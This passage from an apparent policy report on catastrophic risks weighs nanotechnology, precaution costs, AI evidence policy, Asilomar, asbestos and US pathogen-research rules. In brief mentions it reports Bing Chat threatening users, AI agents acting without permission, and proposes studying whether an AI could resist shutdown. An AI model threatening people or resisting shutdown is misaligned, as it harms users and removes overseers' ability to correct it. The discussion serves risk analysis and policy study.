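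1. They scatter "tool" molecules on a silicon surface. A useful one stands upright on three legs and holds up a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine atom on top.
2. They hold a flat silicon chip above the surface and remove two hydrogen atoms from the place on the chip where the carbon should go.
3. They use a voltage to knock off the iodine, which makes the carbon pair reactive.
4. They switch off the voltage, press the chip against the molecule and pull it away. The carbon pair stays on the chip.

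The team arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X and also attached new pairs to ones already in place. Individual steps succeeded 84 to 97 per cent of the time.

Simple mechanical motion can produce precise chemistry, which Smalley thought impossible. The reaction happens in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, and usually gives the intended result, but the researchers had to prepare the surface carefully. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin et al., 2026) reports that on bare silicon the same tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. The researchers then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs, and the new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. At 95 per cent confidence, that record still allows a failure rate of up to 1.8 per cent. The list of reliable reactions has grown since 2003 but is still very short.

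Other researchers let molecules assemble themselves. In DNA origami, a long strand of DNA folds into a shape determined by its sequence. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, report that scientists have made boxes, gears and rotors this way, and that one small batch can contain about a trillion copies. A typical flat piece has around 200 places to attach something, or one every 6 or 7 nanometres, which is far coarser than Drexler's target of 0.1 nanometres. Chemists have also built molecular motors and designed new proteins, but none of these can make a wide range of products from a data file.

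The table compares Drexler's goals with the results from CBN Nano Technologies.

| | Drexler's nanofactory | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of product | 1 kilogram, or about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms if it is pure carbon | 18 carbon atoms |
| Speed | Over a million operations per second per device | One transfer at a time, with a new image after each attempt |
| Errors | As rare as in a computer's digital switches | 3 to 16 per cent of steps when adding carbon |
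| Tools | Machinery that repeats the same operation continuously | A fresh molecule for each transfer |
| Temperature | About 27°C | −269°C for adding carbon, up to −196°C for removing silicon |
| Copying itself | In less than three hours | No ability to do so |

Errors alone would make a large product impossible for now. The longest sequence for which Cowie and colleagues give success rates has four steps, and the chance that all four work is

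0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70

If each step succeeded 97 per cent of the time, a part that needed 1,000 steps would come out perfect about once in 17 trillion attempts. Engineers could do much better if they caught and repaired mistakes. Blue and colleagues have begun to do this by removing stray silicon atoms, but only at the scale of a few atoms.

Speed is an equally large obstacle. If each operation added two atoms, assembling one kilogram of carbon in 10,000 seconds would take 2.5 quadrillion devices, each performing a million operations a second.

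### What forty years without an assembler show

The absence of an assembler is more informative than the long absence of self-improving AI, because a nanofactory would need thousands of kinds of working parts and researchers would have to make simpler machines first. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that a close observer of the field would be extremely unlikely to be surprised by the technology, unless a government developed it in secret.

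Suppose someone gives a 2 per cent chance that a nanofactory able to mass-produce weapons will exist by 2036. The chance that the public would already know of a machine that places thousands of atoms without help is perhaps 95 per cent if such a nanofactory is coming by then, and might be 10 per cent if it is not. No such machine has appeared, so the likelihood ratio is 5 to 90, and the estimate should fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

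This is evidence about timing, but much weaker evidence that molecular manufacturing is impossible, because hardly anyone has tried to develop it. The American government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion in 2015, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to build a nanofactory. The physicist Richard Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years, or about 1 per cent of the programme's 2015 budget each year, would make the field grow significantly. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* considers the problem less urgent because investment is low.

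### Verdict on nanotechnology

| Criterion | Nanomaterials | Molecular manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Met for the people exposed | Met, if nanofactories could make nuclear weapons |
| Scale | Not met | Met in theory |
| Geographical reach | Partly met, through trade in products | Met in theory, because designs and factories could spread |
| Probability | Not met | Not met for the next ten years |
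| Need for global collaboration | Not met, because countries can regulate exposure themselves | Met in theory, because one country's restraint would not bind others |

Nanotechnology does not meet the criteria of actual harm or present capacity. A factory built with it could make nuclear weapons cheaply, and a war fought with those weapons could kill as many people as any threat on the list. But researchers today cannot build even one moving part of such a factory.

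Nanotechnology does not qualify on foreseeable capacity either, a judgement made with moderate confidence. Pamlin and Armstrong guessed that it had a 0.8 per cent chance within a century of reaching their threshold of two billion deaths. There is no risk until somebody builds a nanofactory, so that chance cannot be spread evenly over the century, which would give 0.08 per cent per decade, or 16 times the minimum for a disaster of that size. If the chance of a nanofactory being built by the end of 2036 is 0.1 per cent, even one certain to kill 10 million people would fall short of the 1 per cent minimum for a disaster on that scale. To qualify through a disaster that killed two billion, a nanofactory, if built, would need a 1 in 20 chance of causing one by the same date.

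AI could speed up the development of nanotechnology. Shvydun and colleagues expect it to help with simulations, data and design, but do not estimate how much time it would save. Even with better designs, researchers would still need to run slow experiments near absolute zero.

Any of these precursors would be a good reason to reopen the question:

- a machine that makes thousands of transfers in a row without a person guiding it, with fewer than one error in 1,000;
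- a tool that can pick up new material and work again;
- many tools working at once, or reliable transfers at room temperature;
- a molecular machine that builds a working part of another one;
- a government or large company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on a nanofactory.

If groups like the one at CBN Nano Technologies stopped publishing but kept hiring, that would also be a warning, and the lack of visible progress would no longer be reassuring. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb.

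## Deciding how to act while the evidence is thin

Nanotechnology does not qualify as a global catastrophic challenge, but it would still make sense to pay somebody to watch for the precursors of a nanofactory, because this would cost little. Whether a threat qualifies depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. Whether to act on it also depends on what a precaution costs and how well it works, so governments can have good reason to act before anyone has settled whether a threat qualifies.

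If governments act on a false alarm, they waste money, lose some of the technology's benefits and may find that people ignore the next warning. If they wait too long, the harm may be enormous and impossible to undo. Waiting too long is usually the much worse mistake, though acting on false alarms may be much more common. A government that took precautions against 20 suspected threats might therefore have made the right choice even if only one of them was real.

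### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs *C* a year and removes a share *r* of the risk of a disaster that would cost *L*. If the disaster has an annual probability *p*, the precaution saves *p* × *r* × *L* a year on average. It breaks even when the saving equals the cost:

p = C ÷ (r × L)

For a precaution that costs $10 billion a year and removes 10 per cent of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster,

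p = $10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 0.01

or 1 per cent a year. The table shows how the break-even probability changes if the precaution still costs $10 billion.

| Loss | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Never worth it | 100% a year | 20% a year |
| $10 trillion | 10% a year | 1% a year | 0.2% a year |
| $100 trillion | 1% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.02% a year |

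A risk of 1 per cent a year is about 9.6 per cent per decade, nearly ten times the minimum for a threat that would kill 10 million people. A threat could therefore qualify easily and still not justify this precaution. Other precautions could be worthwhile even against a threat that falls below the minimum. For example, a measure that cost $10 million a year and removed 1 per cent of the risk of a $10 trillion loss would break even if that risk were 0.01 per cent a year, or about 0.1 per cent per decade, a tenth of the minimum.

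People mostly argue about *p*, but *r* can be just as uncertain. A treaty that nobody enforces may remove almost none of the risk. A ban could even increase the risk by driving research to places with worse safety standards, and in that case no value of *p* would justify it.

The break-even point also depends on the value placed on each life. At the $28 million per life that Pamlin and Armstrong used, 10 million deaths would be a $280 trillion loss, and the $10 billion precaution would break even at about 0.036 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent. Even a precaution that passes this test may not be the best use of the money, since another might save more for the same price.

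Asteroids show why the two questions need separate answers. Their expected deaths fell far short of the rough minimum of 100,000 per decade. But if an impact killed everyone alive, the loss would be about $230 quadrillion, at $28 million per life. A hypothetical $100 million survey that removed 10 per cent of the risk would break even if that risk were 1 in 230 million a year. Toby Ord estimates the risk from large asteroids at about 1 in 12 million a year, so the survey would be well worth its cost.

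### Enormous losses and tiny probabilities

The formula becomes much less useful when *L* includes all future generations. With Pamlin and Armstrong's figure of $80 sextillion, the $10 billion precaution would break even at an annual probability of about 1 in 800 billion. Nobody can tell whether a speculative scenario has a probability of 1 in 800 billion or 1 in 800 trillion, so the formula could be used to justify the expense for almost any frightening scenario.

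Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Someone could use the same reasoning to argue against delaying AI, by claiming that delay has a 1 in 800 billion chance of preventing the discovery that would save humanity from some other disaster. Both options would then risk the same enormous loss, and the decision would depend on which of two invented probabilities was larger.

A partial solution is to ignore a scenario until there is some evidence for each of its essential steps, and then calculate with a finite loss, such as the lives of people alive today. This leaves out the permanence of extinction, which may matter a great deal, but it keeps governments from allocating billions on the basis of a number with no evidence behind it.

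### Rules for deciding without reliable probabilities

The break-even formula applies expected value, the rule of choosing the option with the best average result. It works well when people can at least say whether *p* is above or below the break-even point. Other rules are designed to work without a probability.

Under the strong precautionary principle, people who want to use a technology must first show that it is safe. Navaie takes a similar view of AI safety research, arguing that reviewers should treat every safety claim as false until the evidence supports it. No finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose AI system safe, so the strong principle, applied strictly, would forbid all such systems. Navaie does not propose this. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally that the principle can forbid every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. For example, a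 ban on dangerous virus research might prevent an accident but also delay a vaccine.

The weak precautionary principle is much easier to accept. Governments adopted a version of it in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, when they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The principle removes one excuse for inaction, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough or which measures are cost-effective.

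Another approach is to choose an option that does tolerably well across many possible futures. The table gives hypothetical yearly costs, including expected losses, for a threat that would do $10 trillion of damage. The moderate controls cost $20 billion and halve the risk, while the drastic ones cost $300 billion and cut it by 90 per cent.

| Choice | If there is no risk | If the risk is 1% a year | If the risk is 10% a year | Largest regret |
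|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | $0 | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | $600 billion |
| Moderate controls | $20 billion | $70 billion | $520 billion | $120 billion |
| Drastic controls | $300 billion | $310 billion | $400 billion | $300 billion |

A choice's regret in a given future is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for that future. Moderate controls are the best option in only one of the three futures, but they are never disastrously wrong. This method needs no probabilities for the futures themselves, though someone still has to choose which futures to include. If the table also included a future with a 50 per cent annual risk, drastic controls would have the smallest maximum regret.

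Waiting for proof is reasonable when the harm would be small at first and easy to reverse. With a global catastrophe, complete proof might not be available until the catastrophe happens.

Finally, governments and companies can make commitments in advance, such as promising to stop training a model if a specified test shows that it is dangerous. People who disagree about when a danger will appear, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does. But a trigger is useful only if someone notices it in time to respond. At their current pace, AI time horizons would grow roughly a hundredfold in two years. If an international agreement took two years to negotiate, the trigger would have to be set at about a hundredth of the time horizon that people feared.

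Applying all the rules to two cases shows how much depends on the choice between them.

| Rule | Mirror bacteria | More capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong precaution | Ban them | Halt development |
| Weak precaution | Ban them, because little would be lost | Require inexpensive safeguards |
| Expected value | Ban them, unless the risk is extremely small | Depends on disputed probabilities |
| Tolerable results in many futures | Ban them | Moderate controls, unless the worst futures are very bad |
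| Waiting for proof | Wait until one does harm | Wait until an AI system causes a disaster |
| Commitments in advance | Ban them once a mirror-image ribosome works | Pause if a model passes a test of danger |

For mirror bacteria, four of the six rules support a ban now, because the most useful products do not require living mirror cells. For AI, the rules lead to very different policies, because both the benefits and the possible losses are large. People who agree on all the evidence about AI could therefore still disagree about what to do.

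### The evidence dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people understand the harm, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore favoured decisions that people can easily correct later.

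The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma" when governments face it with AI. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is worst for risks that depend on future abilities, because the evidence for them comes mainly from theory, models and laboratory studies. The report itself illustrates the problem, because it covered evidence published before December 2025 and within months was missing the attack on Hugging Face, one of the most informative incidents so far.

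Researchers disagree sharply about how to respond. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Around the same time, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, saying the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science.

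Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a very high standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting that evidence. Companies hold much of the important information and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also find it easier to study harms they can measure in a laboratory. There may be no evidence of a new kind of accident before it happens, as when the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions and exploded on its tenth.

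Casper and colleagues propose different standards for two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is about process. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to delay a ban, but they think it is a reason not to delay process rules, because these rules produce the missing information.

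They list 15 such measures, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined, which included the United States, China and the European Union, fully required independent assessments. They describe the cost of asking a few companies for unnecessary paperwork as practically negligible. That is probably true of registering a model, but less obviously true of an independent assessment, which takes skilled people and could give false reassurance if done badly.

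The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group recommended testing models before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting independent researchers from legal threats. They also favoured stronger general defences, such as better-protected software, which would be useful even if AI added no danger. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence should be needed to justify costly restrictions. The law California passed in 2025 comes close to this compromise, since it mainly requires transparency and incident reports.

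### Objections to acting early

The most common objection to precautions is that they sacrifice benefits, which is a good reason to count lost benefits as part of *C*. If the $10 billion precaution also delayed medical advances worth $50 billion a year, its break-even probability would rise from 1 to 6 per cent a year.

Critics also worry that focusing on distant dangers takes attention from present harms. Bengio and colleagues report that people already misuse AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. If a regulator sent all 20 of its inspectors to look for signs of an AI takeover, it would neglect those victims. But some measures help with both problems. A system for reporting incidents, for instance, could collect cases of both fraud and AI agents acting without permission.

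Precautions can also concentrate power. If a licence to build AI costs $100 million, only the largest companies could afford one. Officials who can forbid research may use that power against their critics. A precaution might therefore reduce one danger but create another. Requiring officials to publish their reasons, allowing appeals and setting an expiry date for restrictions would limit the problem but not remove it.

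People can exploit both fear and doubt. A company can exaggerate a danger so that regulators will shut out its competitors. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later said that demanding scientific proof always leads to inaction and delay. Since both alarm and doubt can be profitable, a person's motives are a poor guide to whether a precaution is worthwhile.

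### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In 1974, scientists had only recently learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and they had little evidence about the risks. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, recalls fears of new plagues and irreversible environmental damage in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004). That July, he and several colleagues published a letter asking others to pause two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria a resistance that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria.

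Many scientists protested, but everybody observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and decided, though not unanimously, that most of the research should resume under strict guidelines.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admitted that their first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched precautions to each. The lowest level required only ordinary good practice, such as wearing a laboratory coat and not eating at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers on leaving and treatment of the waste air. Scientists were to postpone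 a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins.

Two features made the plan easy to revise. Protections would be strictest at first and change as people learned more, with annual meetings to reassess the risks. Berg and colleagues also asked for research on the greatest unknown, whether altered bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. Meanwhile, scientists were developing weakened bacteria that could hardly survive there, which promised to make the experiments many times safer without stopping them.

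By 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments with recombinant DNA, and nobody had documented any harm to public health. The worst fears were probably a false alarm. Safeguards might explain why the early work did no harm, but officials relaxed the rules within a few years and still no harm appeared. The mistake did not delay research much, since the pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Under the strong precautionary principle, the pause might have lasted for decades, and people with diabetes might have gone without the human insulin made by bacteria that American regulators approved in 1982.

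The revision continues. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, proposed to replace the guidelines it introduced soon after Asilomar. *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a draft policy that would cover all biological hazards in laboratories and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

Asilomar is a less useful model for AI than people sometimes suggest. The scientists there belonged to one small profession, depended largely on public grants and had no products to sell yet. An AI company that paused for seven months could lose billions of dollars to its competitors, which may be why OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted only 11 days.

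### Asbestos and the cost of delay

The authorities made the opposite mistake with asbestos. British factory inspectors warned in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. In 1930 government investigators found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined, and the next year Britain introduced dust controls in parts of the industry. Strong evidence that asbestos caused cancer followed in 1955 and 1960. Britain did not ban white asbestos, the last type in common use, until 1999.

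The British authorities took a precaution in 1931 without waiting for proof, but they failed to strengthen it quickly when the evidence pointed to a much greater danger. A fixed review every five years would have forced them to explain why rules designed to prevent lung scarring were still adequate against cancer.

The disease was also slow to appear. If an illness takes 30 years to develop and people use the material at a steady rate, a government that bans it on the day of the first death should still expect about 30 years of new cases. AI can create a similar problem much faster, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

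People who want early action often cite asbestos because its danger turned out to be real, while opponents of early action can cite recombinant DNA because the feared danger did not materialise. Since both cases are chosen for their outcomes, they do not show how often early warnings are right. Together, they support measures that are easy to tighten or relax.

### The American policy on dangerous biological research

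*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes the policy adopted in July 2026 as the American government's first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a microbe or toxin more dangerous. The ban covers federal funding, so it does not yet stop privately funded work.

The policy of the United States Government (2026) bans experiments that meet two conditions. The experiment must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist a vaccine, recreating an extinct one or creating a mirror organism. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". An independent body reviews experiments that might meet these conditions and should make a recommendation within 90 days. Officials must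 review the policy at least every four years.

The ban on mirror organisms is sensible because it has few drawbacks, and so is a definition based on outcomes, because it can cover a new microbe that officials have not listed. But the second condition is so vague that it could include a surge in hospital admissions or trade losses for an important farm product, both far below the scale of a global catastrophe.

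SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has advocated stricter controls but thinks officials could apply the new policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria for deciding which experiments count as high-risk.

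The ban might also sacrifice the benefits of this research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and thinks the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were to stay on hold, and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If most of these projects turn out to be harmless, they will have been delayed because of a false alarm.

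The break-even formula gives a rough upper limit on that cost. Suppose laboratory accidents have a 0.1 per cent annual chance of causing a pandemic as expensive as COVID-19, which cost about $13.8 trillion in lost output. If the policy removed 10 per cent of this risk, it would be worth adopting at a cost of up to about $1.4 billion a year, including the value of the lost research. But an American funding rule has little effect on laboratories elsewhere. If it removed only 1 per cent of the risk, the limit would be about $140 million a year. The policy contains no estimate of its cost or its effect.

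Some of its provisions go beyond dangerous experiments. The government will no longer fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", however harmless. This may serve other security aims, but it is hard to justify as a precaution against pandemics and could hinder cooperation on laboratory safety.

The policy also mostly exempts research done purely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, which avoids burdening a lot of useful work. However, AI can already design working viruses that infect bacteria. Officials have promised to monitor the field but have not said what would make them act. It would be useful for the government to commit in advance, for example by promising to review the exemption if an AI-designed virus infected animals.

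### A procedure for provisional decisions

Governments and foundations do not have to choose between declaring an emergency and ignoring a threat. They can make a provisional decision and set out how they will revise it:

1. **Give the threat a provisional status.** It could be listed, provisionally listed or watched. Provisional listing suits a threat with some evidence for every link in the chain, when the probabilities are still in dispute. A threat with an important link missing should only be watched. The published reasons should include which reading of "currently qualifies" applies.
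2. **Start with cheap, reversible measures.** Incident reports, independent tests and better defences are good candidates. A more expensive measure needs a plausible probability above its break-even point, and a permanent one needs stronger evidence than a temporary one.
3. **Aim research at the weakest link.** The most useful study is one whose result could change the decision. For loss of control, that might be a study of whether an AI system could resist a determined shutdown. Another demonstration that models can write software would add much less.
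4. **Set a review date.** It should depend on how quickly the technology changes. A four-year interval may be adequate for laboratory rules, but at the current rate AI time horizons would grow about 10,000-fold in that time. AI needs a review at least once a year, while five years would be enough for nanotechnology unless one of its precursors appears.
5. **State in advance what would change the status.** The conditions should cover removal as well as promotion, and somebody without a financial interest in the answer should judge whether they have been met.

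Research is worth most when a decision is close. Suppose a threat is equally likely to carry an annual risk of 2 per cent or none at all, so that the average is 1 per cent. The $10 billion precaution described earlier would then break even on average. A study that revealed the true risk would let a government adopt the precaution only if the threat was real. That would be worth an average of $5 billion a year, so even an expensive study would soon pay for itself.

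Under this procedure, a foundation could, for example, put AI-enabled cyberattacks on the watch list in December 2026, because nobody has shown that attackers could keep essential services shut down in many countries. Meanwhile, governments could require operators of these services to report attacks, keep backups offline and practise running their equipment by hand. Researchers would test whether AI agents could defeat those defences on real equipment.

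The foundation would review the status after a year, or immediately if AI-enabled attacks caused long outages in several countries. Such outages would justify at least a provisional listing. If losses stayed low even as attackers gained access to more capable models, the foundation could take the threat off the watch list. In either case, operators should keep their backups and drills, because these also protect against storms and ordinary software faults.
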